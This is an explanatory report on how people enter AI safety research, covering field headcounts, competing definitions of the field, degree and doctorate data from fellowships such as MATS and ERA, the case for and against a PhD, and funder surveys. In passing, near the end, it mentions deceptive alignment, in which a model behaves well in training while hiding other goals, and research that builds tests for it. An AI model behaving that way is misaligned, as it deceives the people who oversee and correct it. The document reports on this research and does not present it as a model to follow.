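# Career paths into AI safety research: degrees, early experience and fellowships, and what the surveys can show

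## The field and the records of who works in it

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It started around 2000 with a handful of writers and philosophers, and by 2025 roughly a thousand people worked in it full time, at AI companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes. The field has no licensing or register of members, so findings about what these people studied or how they got their first jobs depend a good deal on who is counted as part of the field.

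Most of the work falls into one of two categories. Technical research studies the AI systems themselves. Interpretability research, for example, traces the computation inside a model to explain how an input becomes an output. Other technical work measures whether a model could help a user make a chemical weapon or break into a network. Researchers also study how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. In one proposal, called debate, a model defends its answer against a second copy of itself while a human judge watches. The judge may be unable to check the answer directly but can perhaps tell which copy made the stronger case.

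Governance research deals with the laws, institutions and policies around AI systems, including questions such as whether a government should license models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or how an outside auditor could check what a company does. The line between governance and technical research isn't sharp, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has staff doing both.

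### How many people, and who employs them

Most people cite Stephen McAleese's figures for the size of the field. In 2022 he counted about 400 full-time equivalents (part-time work added up into whole jobs), of which 300 were technical. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) raised the total to about 1,100, with 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

He used an AI search tool to list every organisation he could find, estimated the number of staff at each from its website, and added up the estimates. Where only some of the staff seemed to work on safety, he guessed the fraction. The technical list had 67 active organisations with a total of 604 full-time-equivalent staff.

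Sorting that list by type of employer shows roughly where technical researchers work. Frontier labs and other large AI companies employ only about 90 of the 604: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. About 130 are in university groups. The UK institute, with 50, employs nearly all of those in government. More than half of the total work at non-profits and small companies, such as METR (31 people), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Goodfire (29), an interpretability start-up. The largest entries on the non-technical list are the European Union's AI Office, with 50 people, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, with 40.

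People who live on personal grants barely appear because they have no organisation. McAleese had tried to include them in his first count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). After a reader pointed out that several well-known, supposedly independent authors worked for organisations already on the list, he looked up everyone who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. He counted about 80 "other" people, a group that combined independent researchers with academics and trainees.

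He therefore counted the staff of organisations known for AI safety, which includes some people who aren't AI safety researchers and misses some who are. The lists include people who do no research. They count 20 people at Pause AI, a campaign group, and 15 at the funder then called Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). They also count 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a researcher commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

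The omissions are probably larger. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, while McAleese had put the figure at 10. He added that many academics work on safety more or less full time without using the label, and that Chinese institutes were largely absent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. A search that starts from that ecosystem will miss a professor with four doctoral students whose web page lists "trustworthy machine learning". McAleese agreed, and had already said in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that he suspected academic numbers were growing faster than those at the new organisations.

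Large companies are hard to count for a different reason, which is that they seldom publish lists of who works on what. McAleese gave the example of someone who spends half the week on ordinary model testing and half on new alignment methods, whom his count would leave out entirely. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate for Bloomberg and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which she meant as a small number. A full long-haul aircraft carries around 300 people, about three times McAleese's count for the companies, so either he missed most of the companies' safety staff or she counted kinds of safety work that he would leave out.

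There is no good independent check on the total. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports growth from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, but its 2025 figure comes from McAleese. It also includes an estimate that fellowships (fixed-term programmes, usually a few months long, in which newcomers do research under a mentor) would train about 2,000 fellows in 2026, so a headcount from 2025 will soon be out of date.

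Counting authors instead of staff gives far bigger numbers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out relevant papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 9,634 people who had written only on safety, most of whom had written a single paper. Among all authors with at least two relevant papers, 1,233 had written only on safety. That is still twice McAleese's total of 600 technical staff, although two papers in six years is a much looser criterion than a full-time job. His total looks like a fair minimum for technical staff at organisations that call their work safety, but the number of people who do some safety research is certainly several times higher.

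### Who counts as a member

Narrowly defined, AI safety is about preventing catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control or put weapons of mass destruction within more people's reach. 80,000 Hours uses the term this way, and most of the evidence on careers comes from funders and fellowships that broadly do the same.

The meaning of "AI safety" has changed over time, however. According to *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK institute, people worried about human extinction took up the term around 2015 partly because it sounded more legitimate. It also covered work such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. By 2021 "alignment" had become the more popular and more specific word for work on extinction risk. More recently, a researcher told the essay's author that they did alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", where five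 years earlier they might have said the reverse. A survey that asks people whether they work on AI safety will therefore identify somewhat different groups depending on the year.

Some philosophers define the field much more broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, hold that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, whatever the size or kind of harm. Bias, privacy and misinformation then count alongside loss of control. They argue that only this definition explains why philosophical work on power-seeking machines and engineering work on detecting odd inputs are parts of one field. They also argue, on practical grounds, that leaving bias out of the definition excludes the people who study it when governments ask for advice on safety. They deny that their definition includes everything, because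 it leaves out plenty of work on AI and values, such as work on whether an automated authority is legitimate or how AI could make people's lives better.

They also reject a third view, that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the practice of finding hazards in engineered systems and estimating how likely they are. That view would exclude the licensing proposals mentioned above and much of governance research.

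The definition of AI safety determines whose careers a study covers. Safiya Noble, a scholar of information studies who published a book in 2018 on discrimination in search engines, falls outside the narrow definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite her work as an example of what clearly belongs to AI safety. Roytburg and Miller found 7,264 authors who had written only on AI ethics and another 3,792 who had written on both ethics and safety, so the wide definition more than doubles the field's membership. The community it adds draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. The claim that most AI safety researchers trained in computer science could therefore be true under the narrow definition but doubtful under the wide one.

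More than four in five collaborations stay within one of the two groups, so a survey that spreads through personal contacts among safety researchers will mostly miss the people the wide definition would add.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) criticizes the narrow definition of safety, arguing that it determines whose injuries count as a catastrophe and whose count merely as bias. Silva and Oduro had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and they call the definitions they gave it their main design decision. Under the narrow definition, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Evidence about careers also depends on how safety is defined. Nearly all of it covers the narrow group, so we can learn little from it about how someone like Noble came to do her work.

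### How the ways in have changed

The field's earliest members had no programme to apply to. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to 2005. The blog Overcoming Bias followed in 2006, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, wrote the posts there that seeded the discussion site LessWrong. People read, argued online and became known to the few who could hire them. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues treat web forums and career advising as a main channel through which the field's ideas spread.

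Short summer programmes followed. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes a sixteen-day programme with 14 attendees, from undergraduates to assistant professors, and reports that the previous year's programme had produced one full-time and two part-time researchers for the institute. The programme was in its fifth year by August 2019, according to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*. The first AI Safety Camp brought five teams together for ten days on Gran Canaria in 2018. Linda Linsefors and a co-author described it as an "on-ramp" for future researchers. Universities offered a slower route over the same years. The Berkeley centre started in 2016, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy began an annual fellowship for doctoral students. From about 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund, which is linked to effective altruism (a movement about doing the most good with one's time and money),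 gave more of its money to individuals.

The large fellowships came next. MATS, now one of the best known, began in 2021 as a part-time project run by Stanford students. The number of employers grew too. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of events in the field's history, lists 24 new organisations in 2024 alone, although its compiler warns that it covers recent years more thoroughly. The labs have since set up their own programmes. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship for outside researchers, to run from September 2026 to February 2027.

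Some of the older routes into the field have since closed. The Oxford institute shut in April 2024, and MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy the same year. Senior researchers who explain how they entered the field may therefore be describing routes that no longer exist.

### What the records cover

Evidence about these routes comes in five main forms, each of which leaves some people out. Even when a survey is open to everyone, who answers depends on where its organisers advertised it. AI Safety Support, a non-profit that helped newcomers, spread a questionnaire as widely as it could in early 2021. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, one of the people behind it estimated from the timing of the replies that half the respondents came from the audience of one YouTuber, Rob Miles. Most of the other records start from people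 who already have a place in a programme or a job, so these records are prone to survivorship bias, the error of learning only from those who succeeded.

| Kind of record | Who appears in it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | A few dozen people at most, whom the interviewer knew of and who agreed to talk | People outside the interviewer's circle; usually those who tried and gave up |
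| Surveys | Readers of the sites and mailing lists where the organisers advertised, if they chose to answer | People who never saw the survey or ignored it; often academics with few ties to the community |
| Programme reports | Everyone a programme admitted, for as long as its staff can trace them | Applicants it turned down; people who entered the field without it |
| Public profiles (staff pages, LinkedIn, lists of authors) | Anyone with a visible job or publication | People who keep no profile; those who looked for work in the field and found none |
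| Application data | Everyone who applied to a programme or job, admitted or not | People who never applied; in most cases, the later careers of those rejected |

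## Degrees, subjects and doctorates

Most technical AI safety researchers whose education is on record studied computer science, mathematics or physics. The share with a doctorate is much less certain. Published figures range from one in ten to one in two, partly because only some of them count students who had started a doctorate but not finished it.

### Interviews and staff lists

Around 2022 a writer at Nonlinear, a small non-profit, interviewed eleven people about how they came to work on AI safety and wrote up the results as *How to become an AI safety researcher*. All eleven had studied at least one scientific or mathematical subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had started a doctorate and dropped out. Almost all the others had a doctorate or were working on one, often in machine learning, otherwise in a related subject such as cognitive science.

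The group looks less academic in the individual life histories than in that summary. Six of the eleven were still doctoral students, and only two appear to have finished a doctorate. One of those two, Vael Gates, had trained in neuroscience and told the interviewer that they shouldn't count as an AI safety researcher.

The doctorate also played different parts in these careers. Alex Turner was already doing one in AI when he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks from advanced AI, in 2017. He worked through a lot of mathematics from a MIRI reading guide, got an internship at the Berkeley centre in 2018, and then changed both his topic and his supervisor to work on safety. William Saunders took a master's degree that had little to do with safety and spent a year and a half at Google. He went through MIRI's summer programme and an internship at the Oxford institute before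 starting a doctorate in machine learning, which he left without writing a thesis. He then worked on debate and a related method at Ought, a research organisation, and later joined OpenAI's alignment team. John Wentworth's history doesn't mention a doctorate. He was a data scientist for five years, quit in 2018, attended the same MIRI programme and got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for his own research.

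The interviewer warned that the sample wasn't random and that survivorship bias might matter. All eleven interviewees knew of effective altruism or the rationalist community around LessWrong, and most were active in at least one of them, so the interviewer may well have found them through those communities.

Two readers replied with rather different counts. One, an Anthropic employee, had earlier surveyed the company's technical staff, then 24 people. Twelve had doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Nobody had a doctorate in machine learning, although the company had since hired two people who did. Computer science graduates were the largest group among the other twelve, and one person had a GED, the American certificate for people who didn't finish high school. The employee thought Anthropic was too unusual for these numbers to apply to the wider field.

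The other reader used websites and LinkedIn profiles to work out what fraction of the research staff at three non-profits had ever started a doctorate, and found one in eight at Redwood Research, five in eleven at MIRI and one in two at the Alignment Research Center. If those fractions are headcounts, seven of 21 people had started a doctorate, and fewer may have finished. The reader left recent hires out of the Redwood figure and warned that the fractions at these three organisations might be unusually low. Even so, they show that the near-universal doctoral study among Nonlinear's interviewees wasn't typical of the field.

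No newer public count seems to exist for any frontier lab, government institute or governance organisation. The staff figures therefore describe a field of about 400 people, by McAleese's estimate for 2022. Most people now in the field joined later.

### Fellows and applicants at MATS

More recent figures come from fellowships, mainly MATS. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Among the 72 who answered (46% of the alumni), 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% had a master's and 20% had a doctorate. Nobody knows whether the alumni who didn't answer had similar degrees.

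The next cohort, in winter 2023–24, had 63 fellows. Only 10% held a doctorate, another 17% had a master's as their highest degree, and 48% were still studying for a degree of some kind. In total, 28% either held a doctorate or were studying for one. The share with a doctorate may be higher among the alumni, at 20%, partly because they had had between several months and two years after their fellowship to finish a degree.

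MATS (2026) has also analysed its applications from cohort 6.0, in summer 2024, to cohort 10.0, in summer 2026. The applicants' level of education appears in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Completed applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Sum of the four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
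| 7.0 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

Between cohorts 6.0 and 9.0, the doctoral share in the table rose every time, from 20% to 28%, while the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%. These figures don't support MATS's summary, which described a slow trend towards applicants with fewer formal credentials, with the bachelor's share growing and the doctoral share shrinking modestly.

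Only the last row, for 10.0, shows a fall in doctorates, but its four levels add up to just 75% because MATS left out about 550 applicants with no recorded level. Taken literally, the figures would mean that the number of doctoral applicants halved, from about 360 to about 180, while the total number of applicants grew by 70%. It's more likely that the application form or the categories changed. One guess is that the earlier cohorts counted doctoral students together with people who had finished, whereas 10.0 counted only those who had finished. The drop from 28% to 8% would then resemble the difference between 28% and 10% in the winter 2023–24 cohort, where both counts exist. The table shows only that the doctoral share in 10.0 was between 8%, if none of the missing applicants belonged in the doctoral column, and 33%, if all of them did.

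Age limits what all of these figures can show, because in a field this young a fair number of people without doctorates may not have had time to get one. Someone who starts a six-year American doctorate at 22 is 28 when it ends. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on an early 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, most of whom were under 30. Berg and colleagues recruited almost all of them through a post on LessWrong, so the sample probably leans young.

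### Subjects, in technical work and in governance

The MATS figures give levels of education but not subjects. Published biographies of fellows fill some of that gap. ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, England, put short biographies of its two 2026 cohorts online, with 26 people in *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and 24 in *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. It sorts the fellows into three streams: technical safety, technical governance (for example, how to verify what a data centre is doing) and AI governance.

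People in the technical stream come from computer science and mathematics, as expected, but also from less obvious fields. Kyungeun Lim has a doctorate in physics and worked on dark matter and neutrinos. Marek Kowalski is a medical doctor who also has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, for which he studied consciousness under ketamine. Scott Blain came from psychology and now uses his knowledge of how people infer each other's thoughts to test language models for signs of deception. Girish Gupta studied theoretical physics and then spent a decade as an investigative journalist.

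Technical governance is even more mixed. Its 18 fellows include a computer architect, a former quantitative trader with two degrees in mathematics, an Indian lawyer and an Anthropic employee with a master's in theological studies from Harvard. In the AI governance stream, the most common backgrounds are law, politics and public policy. Several people in that stream had long careers first. One worked at the UN Development Programme for nearly a decade, another worked at Google for ten years, and a third had advised the office of Spain's prime minister.

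Ten of the 50 biographies mention a doctorate, whether finished, in progress or on hold. Six are among the 16 technical fellows, three among the 18 in technical governance and one, a philosopher, among the 16 in AI governance. The true numbers are probably a little higher, because people choose what to put in a biography and several list no degrees. Even so, the difference between the streams is large enough to suggest that doctorates are much more common among newcomers to technical research than among newcomers to governance, where work experience seems to partly substitute for a doctorate.

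A single programme, ERA, selected these people and may well have wanted a varied group. Most of them are also still entering the field, so their backgrounds may differ from those of people who have permanent posts. The table below collects the doctoral figures.

| Group | Date | People | Finished a doctorate | Ever started one, including those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear's interviewees | about 2022 | 11 | apparently 2 | nearly all |
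| Anthropic technical staff | about 2022 or earlier | 24 | 12 | not counted |
| Research staff at Redwood, MIRI and the Alignment Research Center | about 2022 | about 21 | not counted | about 7 |
| MATS alumni who answered a survey | 2024 | 72 | 20% | not counted |
| MATS fellows, winter 2023–24 | 2024 | 63 | 10% | at least 28% |
| ERA fellows, both cohorts | 2026 | 50 | at least 4 | at least 10 |

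### What a doctorate supplies

Adam Gleave, who founded the research non-profit FAR.AI, makes the fullest case for a doctorate. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, sets out his view that a doctorate is usually the best training for a research lead, who thinks of research questions, throws out the bad ones and decides what to do when the results come in. Gleave doesn't think most people in AI safety need a doctorate. He says that someone who wants to become very good at running experiments would learn faster as an engineer on a strong team.

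Gleave's argument depends on how quickly people learn whether an idea is good. Testing an idea properly can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell within a meeting that it won't work. A student who brings an idea every week therefore gets some 25 judgements in the time it would take to get one from experiments alone. The student also hears the reasons, and can learn to predict what several good researchers would say. Gleave accepts that the judgements are only as good as the supervisors, and he regards it as a sign of progress when a student starts to disagree with the supervisor.

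He says that independent researchers, by comparison, have the freedom but usually nobody to tell them an idea is bad, and he thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. He adds that employees at companies and non-profits often work on questions someone else chose. One reader objected that mentors were easier to find than he supposed, because programmes such as MATS kept attracting more of them. Another replied that those mentors meet their fellows weekly but only for a few months, and that good judgement about research probably takes years to develop.

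Some readers doubted that universities teach this judgement at all. One thought that many doctorates teach bad methods and pretentious writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave agreed that research groups like this exist and that students should avoid them. But he said that even an ordinary doctorate teaches habits he often found missing in AI safety work, such as comparing a new method with a simple baseline, repeating a training run with different random starting points and reporting the uncertainty in the result. A reader with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience raised an objection that seems to me harder to answer.

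The reader estimated that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and judging research programmes, and the rest on the topic itself.

Nobody has good data on whether a doctorate helps. Gleave's impression is that most research leads in industry seem to have one. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who left a German doctorate in technical AI safety, gives two counterexamples, the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, neither of whom has a graduate degree. Both observations concern people who succeeded. Gleave conceded that he couldn't say how his fellow students would have turned out without a doctorate, and that selection in admissions might explain much of how they did.

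The closest thing to a test again comes from MATS. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examined whether information from fellows' applications, including their level of education, predicted their mentors' later ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* also included education. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the reviewers' score for an applicant's past publications contributed most to predicting whether the fellow published afterwards. These results are some evidence against treating the degree itself as a mark of ability. They provide little evidence about Gleave's claim, because the samples are small, every fellow had already passed selection, and a few months under a mentor is a poor test of whether someone can lead research.

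Doctoral students may also be getting less practice at writing than they used to. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, examined nearly all American science and engineering dissertations from 2019 to 2026. They found AI-generated writing in none from before 2023 and in 29% of those from 2026, so a 2026 doctorate is weaker evidence than a 2019 one that its holder can write up research unaided. Graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research than others from the same programme and year, and more likely to go into industry. Students who already planned to leave academia may have cared less about the thesis, so this doesn't show that AI writing harmed their training.

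The time and money a PhD provides are easier to establish. Gleave describes three to five years of more or less guaranteed funding, enough for two or more risky projects. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late 2024 post for people who had just finished a fellowship, compares this with living on short grants, which had become harder to get. A degree can also be one of the easier ways for foreigners to get the right to work in the United States.

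A few schemes fund doctorates in this kind of research, including the fellowship that Open Philanthropy started in 2018 and the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship for AI safety. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* lists the Buterin fellowship next to a broader one from Google. Britain's Centres for Doctoral Training admit a group of students each year and fund them. In a comment on the 2024 post, Stephen McAleese listed five that cover AI, including one in Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London, and put their acceptance rate at about 10%. Lennart Wachowiak, one of ERA's winter fellows, came from the King's centre.

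*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also argues that a student who takes a university place may add a safety researcher to the world, because the place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation that turns one applicant down will hire somebody else who cares about it. This argument depends on the supervisor letting the student work on safety.

The doctoral title itself matters most outside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates, according to readers of Gleave's post, but a professor needs one. Government agencies also tend to rely on credentials more than small start-ups do, according to the 2024 post, and *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* concedes the same about governance work. Yet in the ERA biographies, governance fellows mention doctorates least, perhaps because a law degree or ten years in government earns the same credibility.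 According to Transformer, years of training and peer review also help scientists earn public trust, and a field that does without them gives up some of that trust.

### What it costs

The most obvious drawback of a doctorate is its length, which ranges from three to seven years depending on the country. Pay is also low. Transformer puts the average computer science stipend at about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

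A student may also spend those years on something other than safety research. Gleave admits that a doctorate does very little to teach people whether a result matters for safety, and he suggests that students learn this at conferences, in internships and in shared offices where safety researchers work. Turner was able to change supervisors, but a student whose professor won a grant for a specific project may not be. Supervisors may also be getting scarcer. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the labs are drawing professors and students away from universities, and a reader of Gleave's post had noticed the same thing among academics willing to supervise safety work, though neither gives a count. Students, at least, seem interested in the field. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super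 hot topic" in computer science departments.

Universities also lack the computing power to train frontier models. Training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university group has, and the companies don't let outsiders look inside their best models. This prevents university researchers from studying how a frontier model changes during training, but interpretability work often uses small models, and a student can build a benchmark or fine-tune a model fairly cheaply. The author who left the German doctorate called the problem medium-sized, but recalled experiments that never happened for lack of computing power.

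Both sides agree that doctoral students are often unhappy. The work is lonely, feedback comes late, and a competitor can publish the same result first. They disagree about whether the alternatives are better. Gleave thinks that independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits may be just as badly off, because the strain comes from open-ended research itself. The former German student expects most people to be happier in another job. Neither gives figures comparing the groups.

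### The argument from short timelines

All of these drawbacks look worse to someone who expects AI to take over research soon. Gleave wrote that a research lead needs about five years of training, so the route looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years and much better if it is ten years away. A reader pointed out that people often confuse "within ten years" with "in ten years", although the first includes the chance that AI arrives next year. Another reader replied that research needn't be useful in every possible future, and that if a doctorate made someone's work three times as good, half the time might be enough.

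A calculation shows that both readers are partly right. If human research stops being useful after T years, someone who starts work now does T years of useful research. Someone who first spends five years on a doctorate, and is then k times as productive, does the equivalent of k(T − 5) years, or none if T is less than five. This assumes, for now, that the doctoral years produce nothing useful.

If T is exactly ten, the doctorate yields more than starting now whenever k is above 2. The reader's factor of three gives 15 for the doctorate and 10 for starting now. If T is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and ten, starting now yields 5 on average and the doctorate yields 1.25k. A factor of three then gives only 3.75, and k must be above 4 for the doctorate to yield more.

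The assumption about the doctoral years matters just as much. Students spend most of their time on research, and for some that research is on safety. If k is three and T is spread evenly over ten years, the two routes come out equal when a year of the student's research is worth a third of a year of direct work. Nobody has measured k, and it surely varies a lot between supervisors.

Expectations about T have changed a lot. In early 2024, most of the researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed did not expect human-level AI within five years. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues were forecasting in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They mean the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65%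 chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

On that forecast, k hardly matters. A student who started in autumn 2027 would finish in the early 2030s, and the doctorate would be worth whatever research the student did in the first months. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, drew a similar conclusion in a talk at Stanford in June 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). If human-level AI came within three years, he said, the path from doctorate to tenure would no longer be a safe choice, and a single prompt might soon outdo two years of a person's work. He still recommended AI safety, interpretability and governance as subjects.

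Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, had answered worries of this kind in September in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (Isola, 2026). He tells students that a doctorate commits them to looking for the frontier of knowledge, and that they can move when the frontier does. He expects people with deep expertise to remain necessary for a long time, perhaps especially if AI becomes smarter than they are, and thinks becoming an expert will take about as many hours as it always has. Chu (2026) likewise expects governments and companies to value trustworthy people who can keep up with AI and direct it (*In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*).

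The disagreement is about whether human experts still add something once AI can do research alone. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher doesn't settle this, because it compares AI working alone to people working without AI, not to the two working together. If AI were better than top experts at virtually everything, Isola's case would have to rest on people wanting somebody who understands the work well enough to check it. That need is more plausible in safety research than in most subjects, but it is a prediction, as is the forecast it responds to. Lifland and colleagues had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive of them had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now inferred.

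A student doesn't have to decide in advance whether a doctorate is the right choice, because it is easy to leave, a point the 2024 post stresses. An application costs about $80, and the whole round takes a few days to a few weeks of work. Many American programmes close applications in mid-December for a start the following September, so an applicant has most of a year to see how AI develops before deciding whether to go. A student can also leave later, although this may annoy the supervisor and make them warier of the next student who wants to work on safety.

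## First contact with the field and first research experience

The AI safety researchers whose early careers are documented mostly heard about the subject in their teens or early twenties, often through a friend, a book or a student group. Their first research came later, sometimes within a year or two and sometimes after seven years. The largest datasets on how this happened are two surveys by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. The funder chose the respondents, and it ran the surveys partly to find out whether its own grants had worked.

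### The funder's surveys of 2020 and 2023

The 2020 survey covered people who were doing or considering "longtermist" work, meaning work intended to make the far future go well. This included AI safety, biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement. The funder's staff asked well-connected people in each field to recommend others whose careers looked especially valuable and who had come to their attention since about 2017. Some of these advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about. The funder invited 242 people, offered each $200 to answer questions that turned out to take about three hours, and received 217 replies.

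Few people refused to take part, so the main concern is how people were selected for invitation. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of fifteen leading universities and that 39% had a doctorate or were working on one. Those figures cover people from several fields whom the funder's advisers rated highly, so the 39% isn't comparable with the doctoral figures for AI safety researchers given earlier.

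Half the respondents who gave an age had come across effective altruism or related ideas by the time they were 20. Another person played some part in that first contact for 36% of respondents, but nobody had introduced more than two of the 217. Rose also added up what respondents said had most increased the good they expected to do. On one measure, organisations got about 40% of the credit, conversations with particular people 30%, books and other writing 15%, and local groups and discussion sites 10%. The student and local groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received between 40% and 55% of the credit given to groups.

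Rose warns that these data mainly describe people who succeeded. The survey reached very few people who had started towards this kind of work and then turned away. Respondents complained more often about organisations and writing from the rationalist community than about other sources, and the survey would have missed anyone whom that community's organisations or writing had put off completely.

In 2023 the funder ran a similar survey with 329 respondents, including staff of AI companies and of technical and policy organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. One open-ended question asked for the four most important influences on their current career path, so an answer could be "my partner" or curiosity. The funder's staff then sorted the answers by hand. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a grantmaker on the team that ran the survey, reports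 the results. This table shows the leading items and those closest to research.

| Influence named among the top four | People (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research's coding courses | 7 | 2% |
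| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, an online reading course | 5 | 2% |

The research programmes score low, but this is weak evidence about how useful they were. The survey mostly covered influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS and Redwood's courses had barely started and few respondents could have attended them.

The figure for university groups may well be too high. The grantmaker says that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that run recruitment programmes, and that people answering a funder's questions may have had its grantees in mind. Some respondents also worked in recruitment, and people who run student programmes are probably more likely than most to have come through one. Nobody knows how large these effects are. The 25% fairly describes the people the funder could reach in 2023 but is a poor estimate for AI safety researchers in general.

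The survey's best-known finding is that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. 80,000 Hours cites this as "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field, which slightly overstates the result because some respondents were only likely to enter the field. 80,000 Hours also came second in the survey and gets money from the same team. The figure shows that people who went into this work remember these programmes as important, but a survey of those people can't show whether they would have gone into it anyway.

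### From first contact to research

The individual answers are private, but the grantmaker asked some people who seemed to be doing valuable work how they came to do it, and published nine of their histories. Most are summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and include the person's own words about what mattered most. The grantmaker admits to some cherry-picking, but the histories show the order of events, which the percentages leave out.

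Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, during his first week at university. He took degrees in cognitive science and computer science in parallel, then a master's in machine learning, and started a doctorate in the same subject to prepare for safety work. He began safety research only in 2022, alongside the doctorate, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He then paused the doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. While there, he decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding different goals, and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo Research to build them. He says the company "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", which gave him time to work out an agenda and find his first colleagues.

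Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, read LessWrong at school but didn't expect advanced AI any time soon. He came back to the idea around 2020 through effective altruism, while doing a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland and helping to run the effective altruism student group there. He worried first about climate change, then about nuclear winter, which he modelled, and then about AI after reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and applied to two research institutes, but both rejected him, and he then joined the MATS pilot. During its research phase he sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and they invited him to help run it.

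In both cases the interest came years before the research, with a programme in between. Kidd kept going after two rejections. Other people presumably gave up after the same two, but a grantmaker looking for successful researchers would have no reason to ask them for their stories.

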